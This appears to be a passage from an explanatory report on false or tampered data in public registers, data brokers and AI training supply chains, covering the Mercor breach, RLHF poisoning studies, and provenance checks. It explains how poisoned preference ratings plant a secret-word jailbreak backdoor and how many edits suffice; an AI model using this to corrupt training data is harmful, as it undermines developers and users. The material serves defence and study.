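The hoax did not require breaking into EDGAR. A buyer must be able to file an offer without the target company's permission, since the target may not want to be bought. In 2015, anyone with an EDGAR login could therefore submit a document that appeared under Avon's name, and the SEC did not verify the people who held logins, according to Fortune's *SEC enables Avon stock scam and doesn't seem to care* (2015). An SEC spokesman told the magazine that filers are responsible for the truth of their filings and that the SEC receives about 4,000 a day.

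Eighteen months later, a man in Virginia copied the idea. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Virginia Man Arrested And Charged In Manhattan Federal Court*), he had read an article about the Avon case a few days earlier. Prosecutors said he applied for access to EDGAR on 8 November 2016 in the name of a Chinese investment firm, and the next day filed an offer to buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, for $12.50 a share. He also bought options that would gain value if the price rose. Fitbit's shares rose from their previous close of $8.55 to $9.27 after the filing became public. A court later sent him to prison, according to the SEC's *Mark E. Burns, Robert W. Murray* (2018).

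The size of the rise gives a rough idea of how many investors believed the offer. If they had all been certain of it, the price should have come close to $12.50. If *p* is the probability that the market gave to the offer:

*9.27 = p × 12.50 + (1 − p) × 8.55*

This gives a *p* of about 18%, even at the day's highest price. The estimate ignores any other news about Fitbit, and some investors may have expected a genuine bid to fail. Still, most of the market seems to have doubted the filing, yet it briefly added more than $100 million to the company's value.

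Unlike a share price, a database field usually can't reflect doubt in this way. When software copies a turnover figure from a register, it stores the full amount, however unlikely it is.

The SEC and the prosecutors do not say whether people or trading programs bought the shares. Both cases are therefore evidence that false filings can mislead a market, but not that they misled an AI system.

More recently, the SEC has alleged a different use of false filings on its systems, which is to make supposed investment advisers look legitimate to small investors. It charged 38 of these advisers in August 2026. According to the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026), they gave business addresses where they had no presence and telephone numbers that were disconnected or belonged to others. Many of the figures they reported were identical or nearly identical to those of other supposed advisers. None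 of the allegations has been proven, as Investment Executive's *Scammers use false SEC filings to dupe investors* (2026) notes.

These advisers had filed as "exempt reporting advisers", which report to the SEC but are not registered with it. An investor who found one of these filings on the SEC's website could easily miss the distinction. An AI assistant asked whether a firm was genuine could miss it too, although the SEC describes only attempts to deceive people.

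### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

A campaign funded by the broadband industry was responsible for about 8.5 million of the fake comments. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* reports that one 19-year-old student apparently submitted another 7.7 million, more than a third of all the comments the FCC received. The source of the remaining fake comments is unknown.

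Many of the names belonged to real people. Companies working for the industry's campaign copied them from existing lists, and one set came from a data breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). The investigation found no evidence that the broadband firms had direct knowledge of this. In 2023, three companies that had supplied fake comments agreed to pay $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

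The FCC's archive accurately recorded the comments it received, but their number was a misleading measure of public opinion because some were fake. A language model asked to summarise the comments would be misled in the same way unless someone had removed the fakes first. This case, too, is general fraud, since the comments were meant to influence a government decision, not a model.

The false names could also do harm outside the FCC, because anyone who copied the archive to build profiles of individuals would have attached political opinions to people who had never expressed them.

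### How brokers turn one record into several

Data brokers are companies that collect records from many sources, combine them into profiles of people or businesses, and sell access to those profiles. Their customers include employers, landlords, lenders and other brokers.

The broker first copies the records, then decides which of them refer to the same person or company. Company records are fairly easy to match because each company has a registration number. People are harder. Companies House publishes only the month and year of a director's birth, so a broker may have little more to go on than that and a name. The number of wrong candidates is easy to estimate:

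*expected number of other matches = (directors with the same name − 1) ÷ number of possible birth dates*

If 1,000 directors share a common name and their births are spread evenly over 50 years (600 months), each has on average about 1.7 namesakes born in the same month. With full dates of birth, the average would fall to about 0.05. Companies House can now link a person's directorships through the personal code it issues after an identity check, but the code is private, so a broker cannot use it.

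After matching the records, the broker merges them into one profile and sells it. The buyer may see a director's name, an address and a turnover figure without being able to tell which source each came from.

A false entry can spread from the register to other sources. If the joinery firm's director files accounts with a turnover of £900,000 instead of £300,000, a credit data company copies the figure, a business directory buys it from that company, and a trade website uses the directory for an article. The lender's assistant then finds the same number in the register and in three other places. All four depend on the director's filing, so their agreement is no evidence that the figure is right.

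### Errors in background checks

Criminal records show how far brokers' copies can differ from the official version. The sociologists Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart studied 101 people in New Jersey who had each faced at least one criminal charge. According to Criminal Legal News, they compared each person's official state record with a report from a regulated background check company and another from a "people search" website.

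In the regulated reports, 60% of participants had at least one false positive, an entry that did not match the state's record of them. On the people search website, 50% did. Omissions were more common, affecting 90% of participants in the regulated reports and 92% on the website. According to The Appeal, an earlier version of the study found that all three sources agreed on a person's correct history only 8% of the time.

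The researchers think the main cause is probably faulty matching software. The University of Maryland's *Study shows background checks don't always check out* explains that the companies link records by name, alias and date of birth. Some reports also left out how a case had ended, so an employer could see a charge without learning that the court had dismissed it.

The sample was small, and legal aid organisations had referred the participants, who may have been more likely than others to have problems with their records. The percentages therefore don't apply to the general population, most of whom have no criminal charges that a broker could misreport. They also measure how many people had at least one error, so they don't show what proportion of all entries was wrong.

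The study shows automated systems producing false information from public records without any attacker. An attacker could exploit the same weak matching to damage a person's record, but the study does not test this.

### Why a correction may not reach the copies

If Companies House removes the joinery firm's false accounts, a broker that replaces its whole copy every month will drop them at the next update. Another broker may collect only new filings and miss the removal, because there is no new filing to collect. The business directory bought its data from a broker and may have no contact with Companies House.

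The false figure can even return if the first broker also buys data from the directory, because the broker's software may fill the missing turnover in its own profile with the directory's old number. The director would then have to find out which companies had the figure and have each copy corrected separately. Laws on accuracy may require some of those companies to respond, but the director still has to discover the error.

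Companies House's default addresses pose a similar problem. The UK government's *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register* reports that Companies House had removed 151,000 company addresses since March 2024, partly to protect people whose home addresses others had used without permission. A broker's older copy of the register may still link those people to companies they have never heard of.

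Regulators also have to decide whether to delete a false document or leave it in the archive. The hoax Avon filing was still on the SEC's website when Fortune wrote about it, and was the first thing anyone searching for the company would see. In 2026, by contrast, the SEC's website no longer carried the filings of the 38 supposed advisers. Deletion protects new readers but makes it harder for someone with an old copy to find out why the original has disappeared.

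A visible warning on the original entry would help both groups. Companies House plans to add notes to the register where someone has missed the legal deadline for an identity check, according to ABC Money. An AI system will benefit only if the software that copies the entry also copies the note.

### A false filing at the lender

The effects of a false filing on the imaginary lender depend on which field is false and which system reads it. Suppose a fraudster files false accounts for the joinery firm, adds himself as a director and then applies for a loan in its name.

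| System | When the filing takes effect | False accounts | False director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | When the software looks up the firm to score the application | The firm looks safer than it is | No effect, unless the lender turns directors' histories into numbers |
| AI assistant | When a loan officer asks for a summary | The summary repeats the false turnover | The summary presents the fraudster as a director |
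| Assistant with permission to act | When it contacts the firm | It may request the wrong documents | It may send confidential documents to the fraudster |
| Retrained risk model | Months later, once the loan's outcome is known | The false figures become a training example | No effect, with the same exception |

If Companies House removes a fraudulent filing before a lender's software looks up the firm, the lender can avoid the false figures, though a broker may still send them. If Companies House removes it after the lookup, the lender's database will keep the old values until the software checks the register again. An assistant that reads the register live could then name the right directors while the risk model still uses the fraudster's accounts.

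This example is hypothetical. The victims in the official accounts of the SEC and Companies House cases are investors, companies and people whose details others misused. In the DuckDuckGo incident described earlier, an AI system did repeat a false story, but the story came from ordinary web pages, not an official register.

The lender also has to decide what to do with the false accounts when it retrains the risk model. If it replaces them with the correct ones, the model will learn from figures that the lender did not have when it made its decision. If it keeps them and the fraudster never repays, the model will learn that a firm with excellent accounts defaulted, which slightly lowers the scores of honest firms with similar accounts. It is better to label the case as fraud and leave it out of the data on ordinary defaults. The lender can do this only if it hears about the correction and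 has kept a copy of the data its software received on the day of the application.

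## What follows when a data vendor is breached?

An intruder who breaches a data vendor can learn its customers' secrets by copying files, and may change how their models behave by editing them. Customers usually can't check a delivery for edits against a public original, because the vendor makes its data to order. The breach at Mercor, a US vendor that works for several leading AI companies, was certainly a theft, but it is harder to establish whether the intruder also changed anything.

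### What vendors make

After a language model's initial training, developers improve it with examples that people have written or judged. Mercor recruits specialists for this work. According to the Swedish news report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in Dagens PS, these specialists write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough for the model to get wrong, then correct its answers. Developers can fine-tune the model on the corrected answers.

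Other contractors write prompts, judge a model's reasoning and grade its output for accuracy, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Their ratings teach the model which answers people prefer. Vendors also supply tests that a developer can use to compare models or reward a model during training.

Rival laboratories often use the same vendor. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). A competing vendor, Surge AI, supplies all three and Meta. One reason is that qualified people are scarce. Mercor's chief executive says demand from laboratories is three to four times what the company can supply. A vendor that has found and tested a thousand doctors can offer them to another laboratory at little extra cost, and can reassign them when a project ends.

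Data vendors also have few companies to sell to. Model developers accounted for about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information. Futurism reports that the contractors often don't know whose model they are training.

The drawback is that a single breach can affect several competitors. Kroll, a company that helps organisations respond to data breaches, has figures on shared suppliers in general. Outside suppliers exposed nearly seven in ten of the people affected by the breaches it handled, according to Help Net Security's *Breach victims discover their data was held by companies they've never heard of* (2026). Technology companies accounted for only 6% of the cases but 60% of the people:

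*people per technology case ÷ people per other case = (60 ÷ 6) ÷ (40 ÷ 94) ≈ 23.5*

The average breach at a technology company therefore affected more than 20 times as many people as the average breach elsewhere. These are privacy breaches in Kroll's own cases, which may not be typical, and a few very large ones could account for much of the difference. The figures are for people affected, so they don't show how many training datasets intruders reached.

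### How the attackers reached Mercor

Mercor used LiteLLM, an open-source software library that connects applications to many companies' language models. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, a public site where programmers download software. LiteLLM's makers say they believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used when preparing releases (*Security Update*, 2026). Someone had compromised Trivy, and the attacker apparently used stolen credentials to bypass LiteLLM's normal release process.

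The malicious code searched each computer for passwords and access keys, including those for databases and cloud services, and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. Users who had set their software to install only a specific earlier version were safe.

LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, says in a security alert that the block came at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. The difference matters to a company checking whether it installed one of them. More than 2,500 organisations were affected, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026). Mercor was the first to officially acknowledge being affected, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which monitors cyberattacks.

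The intruder had access to Mercor's systems for much longer than the malicious software was online. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors, dates the access to between 24 and 30 March. Stolen passwords keep working until someone changes them, so removing the malicious software is not enough to lock a thief out.

### What the thieves took

Mercor has confirmed that the intruder downloaded data but has not published a full list of what was taken. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that the gang claimed hundreds of gigabytes. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include workplace chat messages from Slack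 and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the thieves may have obtained customers' datasets and details of those customers' secret projects. The breach may have exposed training methods too, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A laboratory's instructions to contractors can reveal which weaknesses it is trying to correct and what it considers a good answer. Stolen tests would also lose some value if someone published them, because later models might learn the answers from the web.

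### Meta's suspension and the lawsuits

Meta suspended its work with Mercor in early April. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its proprietary data, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. OpenAI said its users' data was not affected.

Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April. By 23 April there were at least seven proposed class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes what it calls "speculative claims". Another suit also names LiteLLM as a defendant and relies partly on an Illinois law about using AI to analyse video interviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March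 Data Breach*.

The first suit alleged that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Mercor (2026) gave no number when it announced the results of its investigation on 25 June, but said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. Forty thousand would be about 0.8% of them, so both descriptions could be right.

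Mercor also called the effect on customers' information "very limited", because many customers have contractors work on their own platforms. It added that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. That second claim is hard to reconcile with the Chinese article of 22 July, which cites Wired for Meta's suspension of work and says Meta had not yet resumed. Perhaps Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

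Mercor kept growing after the breach. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, about double that of October 2025, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). It is now also seeking customers among Chinese AI developers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

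### The Claude Mythos claim

The stolen information may have helped outsiders gain access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is particularly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because of this ability.

According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a worker at an Anthropic contractor used existing access to enter Claude Mythos's protected environment, then let colleagues use it. The group guessed the model's online location from knowledge of Anthropic's file systems and the names of earlier models, which reportedly came from the Mercor breach. The group is said to have used Mythos only for simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid attracting attention.

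Tom's Hardware attributes the story to Bloomberg and adds no evidence for the link with Mercor, which did not address the link in its June statements. If the account is right, the stolen information only helped the group find the model, and the group relied on the worker's access to get in. Even so, a theft at a data vendor could then put a customer's model at risk without affecting any training data.

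### Did anyone change the training data?

Nobody has publicly shown that the intruder changed any training data at Mercor. Social Media Today wrote that the attack "could have compromised data integrity", but offered no evidence. Mercor's statements describe only unauthorised access and downloading, and the company has not said whether its investigators looked for changes. The public accounts of the CRM thefts described earlier also do not establish whether any data was changed.

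The intruder could conceivably have altered the company's data. The malicious code looked for database passwords and cloud keys, some of which allow editing as well as reading. The intruder's permissions at Mercor are not public. An extortion gang has little reason to edit records quietly, but the group behind the LiteLLM attack reportedly planned to work with other criminals, who might have had different aims.

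To rule out tampering, a customer needs records that the intruder could not reach. If a laboratory received a dataset on 10 March, it can compare its own copy with the vendor's current one. But if an expert wrote an answer on 26 March and the laboratory received it on 2 April, there may be no earlier copy to compare. The laboratory would then need logs showing which accounts created and edited the answer, and when. These logs are reliable only if the vendor stored them separately, because an intruder with enough access could otherwise have edited them too.

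Logs may not reveal tampering either, because an intruder who used a contractor's account would appear in them as that contractor. The vendor could then ask the contractor to confirm a sample of the work. Signed deliveries would not reveal changes made before signing. LiteLLM (2026) reports a similar problem on 21 October 2026, when an attacker got LiteLLM's own release system to build, sign and publish another malicious version.

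After the March attack, LiteLLM checked its earlier releases for changes. It calculated a digital fingerprint of each of 40 published files, searched the files for known signs of the attack and compared their contents with the corresponding source code. All 40 were clean. This worked because the source code was a separate record of what each file should contain. But an expert's opinion that one answer is better than another may exist only as a single database entry, with no separate record to compare it with.

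When contractors work on a customer's own platform, the customer has its own copies and logs, which would make changes to the data easier to rule out. Mercor said this arrangement was why the theft was limited.

### What poisoned ratings can do

Experiments on ratings give some idea of what an intruder could achieve by changing them. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The scores predict people's choices as follows:

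*probability that people prefer answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))*

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the predicted probability is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the ratings. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tested an attack on this method in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They simulated a dishonest rater who added a secret word to harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy in recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present, slightly worse than guessing.

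The language model was harder to corrupt. In tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters, the researchers had to poison about 5% of the ratings before the backdoor carried over to the finished model. The reward model only scores what the language model writes, so the language model has to produce some harmful answers before training can reinforce them.

Other experiments needed fewer poisoned ratings. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues made models write favourably or unfavourably about a chosen subject. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan and colleagues attacked direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the ratings without a separate reward model. They also selected the examples that would have the most influence. The last column of the table applies each percentage to an imaginary dataset of 100,000 ratings.

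| Experiment | Effect | Share of ratings poisoned | Number in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | A secret word unlocks harmful answers | About 5% | 5,000 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | The model praises or criticises a chosen subject | 1% to 5% | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | A trigger unlocks harmful answers | 0.5% | 500 |

The models in these experiments were small by current standards, and laboratories do not publish enough about their training to show how well the results apply to them. The attack may also depend more on the number of poisoned ratings than on their percentage. Souly and colleagues found this pattern for backdoors in other kinds of training, and if it also holds here, a larger set of ratings would offer less protection than the table suggests.

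A dishonest contractor who rated 50 pairs of answers a day would need 100 working days to submit 5,000 ratings. An intruder who could edit the vendor's database could change that many within seconds, and could read the whole dataset first to choose the most influential examples. A single wrong rating would not look suspicious, since honest raters often disagree. But 5,000 edits in one night should be easy to spot if the vendor keeps and reviews a log of edits.

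## What do hashes, signatures and provenance records prove?

Hashes, signatures and provenance records can prove that data has not changed since a certain moment, or that the holder of a particular key approved it, but not that the data was true. They stop some of the attacks described so far and can help a company find out where a false record came from.

### What each tool proves

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces a code of 256 bits, whether the input is one loan application or a whole film. If someone changes a single digit of a turnover figure, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. To check a file, the recipient calculates its hash again:

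*the file is unchanged if hash(file received) = hash(file published)*

A matching hash proves that the received file contains the same bytes as the file the published hash was computed from. The recipient has to get the published hash from somewhere the attacker cannot alter, because anyone who can replace both the file and the hash can make them match.

A digital signature links the hash to a signer. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. According to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Strictly speaking, it proves that someone with access to the secret key signed the information, and that may be a thief or a program that signs thousands of files without anyone reading them.

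An append-only log is a history to which a program can add entries but whose old entries it cannot change unnoticed. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one:

*hash of entry n = hash(contents of entry n + hash of entry n − 1)*

Each entry in a hash-chained log stores the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. The log's owner could hide the edit by recalculating all the later entries, so an outsider has to keep a copy of the latest hash. If the log still matches that copy, nobody has rewritten the history up to that point. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed log of this kind for changes to AI data. If the database fails its check before a training run, they advise developers to stop the run and audit the data. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log for web datasets, which would help expose a maintainer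 who gave different lists to different users.

Content credentials are signed details of a media file's origin and edits, attached to the file. They prove that someone declared that origin and those edits. The NSA and its partners quote earlier guidance that these details alone do not show whether the content is true.

A bill of materials for AI, or AIBOM, is a structured list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. The G7 group proposes ten items of information about each dataset, including its hash, its licence, its provenance and the method used to create any synthetic data. None of this is mandatory, and the group says an AIBOM is not enough by itself to make a supply chain more secure. An AIBOM proves that its author listed certain datasets, but the author may have left others out. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from a US think tank, points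 out that an AIBOM also cannot fully capture the state of a system that retrieves outside data while running.

### A false record that passes every check

Suppose the joinery firm's director types a turnover of £900,000 instead of £300,000, and the broker and the lender use all five tools. The broker's software hashes and signs the application as soon as it arrives and adds it to a log. The director also uploads accounts that show the same false figure and carry content credentials from the accounting program that created them. A few months later, the lender trains its risk model on the broker's data and lists the dataset in an AIBOM.

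| Tool | What the lender finds | Why the false turnover passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record matches the one the broker hashed | The director had already typed £900,000 |
| Digital signature | The broker's signature is valid | The broker's software signs every application |
| Append-only log | Nobody has changed or removed an entry | The first entry already contains £900,000 |
| Content credentials | The accounts come from the named program and have no later edits | The director typed the false figure into that program |
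| AIBOM | The broker's dataset is on the list, with the correct hash | The list describes the dataset and does not check its records |

All five results are correct. ASD's ACSC warns that hashes and signatures do not cover changes made "prior to publishing". Here the figure was false from the start, so there was no change to find, even before publishing.

A loan officer who sees the word "verified" beside the record could easily think someone has checked the turnover. A label such as "stated by the applicant, unchanged since 3 March, not checked" would be more accurate. The log would still be useful if the lender later suspected fraud, because it would show that the broker's staff had not altered the figure after it arrived.

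### Where a hash works, and what it costs

A hash is very effective against split-view poisoning because the attacker's image has a different hash from the original, so the download software can discard it. Carlini and colleagues consider this protection perfect if the maintainer calculated the hash before the attacker took over the address. A hash calculated afterwards would match the attacker's image, and the software would accept it.

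Hashes help only if the download software checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, had published hashes before the researchers contacted their maintainers, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download programs could check them. Most people download larger datasets with the same tool, which accounted for 75% of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added an optional hash check to that tool, which could protect many users.

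Hash checks also reject harmless changes, which is their main drawback. A website may compress its pictures to save space, crop them for a new page design or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these edits changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on CC-3M by comparing the original images, downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023.

| Images in CC-3M | Number |
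|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and unchanged | 1.1 million |
| Still online but changed | 1.8 million |

The loss caused by the check is:

*share of available images rejected = 1.8 million ÷ 2.9 million ≈ 62%*

A developer who enforced the check would keep only a third of the original dataset. Hardly any of the rejected images can have come from attackers, since the researchers searched CC-3M for a real attack and found no sign of one.

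A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar codes, so a resized image can still pass the check. This would save many harmless images from rejection, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its code is close enough to the original's. Carlini and colleagues conclude that avoiding the loss of harmless images will take new kinds of defence.

The NSA and its partners advise curators to download the images again from time to time and review any that have changed. At five seconds an image, reviewing 1.8 million would take 2,500 hours. A large company could afford that, but many public datasets have no budget for it.

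The lender would have a similar problem if a broker started writing "Limited" instead of "Ltd" in company names. The hash of every affected record would change, even though the facts were the same. Hashing each field separately would limit the false alarms to the name field. The NSA and its partners also recommend saving an altered item as a new entry that notes what changed, instead of overwriting the old one.

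### How much provenance do developers record?

The public evidence suggests that most developers record little about where their data came from. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, traced 1,858 fine-tuning text datasets in 44 widely used collections back to their original sources in a 2023 paper, also called *The Data Provenance Initiative*. The group's audits found that many datasets had no clear licence and that some hosting sites listed more permissive terms than the creators had intended, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026).

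Jewitt and colleagues did a newer audit of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. They examined 152,246 models, nearly all with at least one "like" from a user, and linked 39,942 (26%) to a training dataset. Nearly a fifth of the dataset names they found did not lead to an identifiable dataset.

Such percentages depend on what counts as disclosure. Jewitt and colleagues counted a model if the page of any model it was built on named a dataset. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a fine-tuned model as "not disclosed" if its page does not mention the fine-tuning data, even when the original model's data is public. This stricter rule is better for detecting poisoning, since a few dozen fine-tuning examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

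Jewitt and colleagues also measured how often copyright notices, a simple form of provenance, survive copying. Common open licences require anyone who redistributes a work to keep its notice. When a dataset came with a complete licence and notice, only 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice, and 5.75% of applications kept the notice of a properly documented model. Developers probably lose optional provenance details even more often.

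The largest measurement of AIBOMs is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), which used an OWASP tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every AIBOM had the required basic fields, which contain only the minimum needed to identify the model, but information specific to AI, such as limitations and responsible use, was often thin or missing. Because the researchers generated the AIBOMs themselves from public pages, the results reflect what developers had written there and don't measure how many companies issue AIBOMs.

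Commercial developers may keep better records internally, but outsiders can't see them. Friedman and Leiserson report that many of the largest developers treat the origin of their training data as a trade secret. They want AIBOMs to mark such gaps as unknown, so that buyers can tell whether someone looked for the information and couldn't get it, or never looked.

Companies are also developing common standards. In July 2024, Mastercard, Pfizer, Walmart and 16 other members of the Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, published the first version of its data provenance standards, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A committee at the standards organisation OASIS Open took over the work and completed a draft for public review in May 2026. The ballot on the draft needed five votes in favour and received six (Kelly, 2026, *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*),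 so the group that decides is small. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a separate data provenance standard, which reached its final draft in July 2026.

Support from large companies makes suppliers more likely to use the same format eventually, but it doesn't show how many of them record provenance now. OASIS Open reports that Hugging Face's model pages already include the Alliance's framework. Erfan and colleagues found gaps on those pages, which suggests that many developers leave such fields empty.

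### What merging, cleaning and rewriting remove

Provenance is easiest to lose when software changes the data. Suppose the lender receives a second record for the joinery firm from another broker, with a turnover of £310,000 copied from last year's accounts. A clean-up program merges the two records and keeps the newer figure, £900,000. The merged record's hash matches neither original. Losing the £310,000 figure is more serious, because the disagreement between the brokers was the lender's best sign that something was wrong.

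Cleaning can also create new values. If a record is missing its turnover figure, a program may insert the median for joinery firms, and the risk model will treat that median like any reported figure.

A language model removes even more information about sources. The lender's assistant may turn the director's claim into "an established firm with a turnover of about £900,000", leaving out that the figure came from the applicant. The lender can record which documents the model received, but will find it much harder to establish which of them led to a particular sentence. If the lender later fine-tunes a model on such summaries, the AIBOM may list the dataset as "internal loan summaries", with no mention of the broker.

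To avoid these losses, the lender would need lineage for each record, a history that follows a value through every change. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from an industry group, advises developers to log every change to the data with the operation, its settings and the tool used. For the joinery firm's turnover, that might look like this:

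| Step | What happens to the turnover | What the lender needs to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The director types £900,000 | Who stated it, when, through which form, and whether anyone checked it |
| Merging | The program keeps £900,000 | The rejected £310,000, its source and the rule that chose between them |
| Cleaning | £900,000 becomes 900, in thousands | The original value, the operation and the program's version |
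| Summary | The assistant writes "about £900,000" | The documents and instructions the model received, and the model's version |
| Retraining | The value becomes part of a training example | Which training run used it |

With such a history, the lender could respond much faster to a breach at the broker, because it could list every record that arrived during the breach and the loan decisions and training runs that used those records. Without the history, the lender might have to distrust everything the broker had ever sent.

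Hashes take up little space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for all five billion images in LAION-5B would need about 160 gigabytes, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images. Keeping old versions of the data takes more space. The lender may also have to delete personal details, which is difficult if they are in a log designed to keep everything permanently. It could store the details elsewhere and put only their hashes in the log, adding random characters before hashing because a turnover figure alone is easy to guess.

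Few companies are likely to have all this yet. ASD's ACSC says lineage tracking is still in development, and Friedman and Leiserson say the fields for recording how data was processed are "not well defined in 2026". They add that a buyer may be unable to know what happened to the data before it arrived. The lender can log its own changes, but it depends on the broker for anything earlier. If the broker's employee enters "audited accounts" as the source of the £900,000, the lineage record will preserve that claim too, and the lender will have to ask for the accounts to find out that it is false.

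## How do companies vet suppliers and their data, and how well does it work?

Vetting catches careless suppliers and crude attacks fairly well, but a careful attacker can get past most checks. Before using a supplier's data, a company can review the supplier, keep the data separate, look for unusual records, compare them with other sources and train a trial model.

Suppose the lender wants to add a new broker, which offers a file of 40,000 past loans for training and a daily feed of new applications.

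### What agencies recommend and what companies do

Government security agencies recommend nearly all of these steps, starting with a review of the supplier. The lender should ask how the broker protects its systems, who can edit its records, where it gets its data and how quickly it would report a breach. The contract determines whether the broker has to keep its promises. The agencies also advise buyers to prefer trusted providers, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee security, since Mercor was supplying several leading laboratories when an intruder got in.

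The Coalition for Secure AI advises developers to record how much of the training data comes from each kind of source. In its example, 80% comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Giving a new source a small share limits attacks whose success depends on the percentage of data poisoned, but it may not stop a backdoor that needs only a few hundred examples.

There is less evidence of what companies do in practice. In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% of the 18 respondents (about five people) reported that their organisation had changed vendors because of trust or compliance problems. This suggests that some companies act on doubts about a supplier, but it doesn't show how they check data.

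The companies named in earlier sections mostly reacted to known problems, as Meta and OpenAI did after the Mercor breach. An exception is TildeOpen, whose developers excluded the Pravda network's sites before training. Outsiders cannot judge how well the largest developers vet their data, since many keep its origin secret.

### Quarantine and the first checks

When the broker's file arrives, the lender should put it on a system isolated from its loan software and keep an unaltered copy. Automated tools then scan the file for malware and check its format, for example that every row has the expected fields and every turnover is a number.

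Content checks look for values that make no sense, such as a firm's trading start date that falls before its director's birth, or the same telephone number on 300 applications. Once the file has passed, an authorized employee releases it to the internal systems.

The daily feed goes through the same steps in batches. The lender must also keep its AI assistant from searching the quarantined records, because a hidden instruction in an unchecked note could take effect before anyone releases the note.

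These checks mostly find mistakes. A turnover of £900,000 is plausible for a joinery firm, so the director's false figure would pass. For the same reason, Poison Fountain's faulty code passed the public StarCoder2 filters almost as often as ordinary code did.

The checking software can be a weakness. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a compromised software package could silently alter training data, and that flaws in cleaning tools could let an attacker poison a dataset. The lender should compare the cleaned file with the copy it kept and look into any change the cleaning rules do not explain.

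### Why most alarms are false

Anomaly detection software scores each record by how much it differs from the rest and flags those that score above a threshold.

When poisoned records are very rare, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a dataset has 10 million records, of which 250 are poisoned, and the filter catches 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

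*real alarms = 250 × 0.90 = 225*

*false alarms = 9,999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000*

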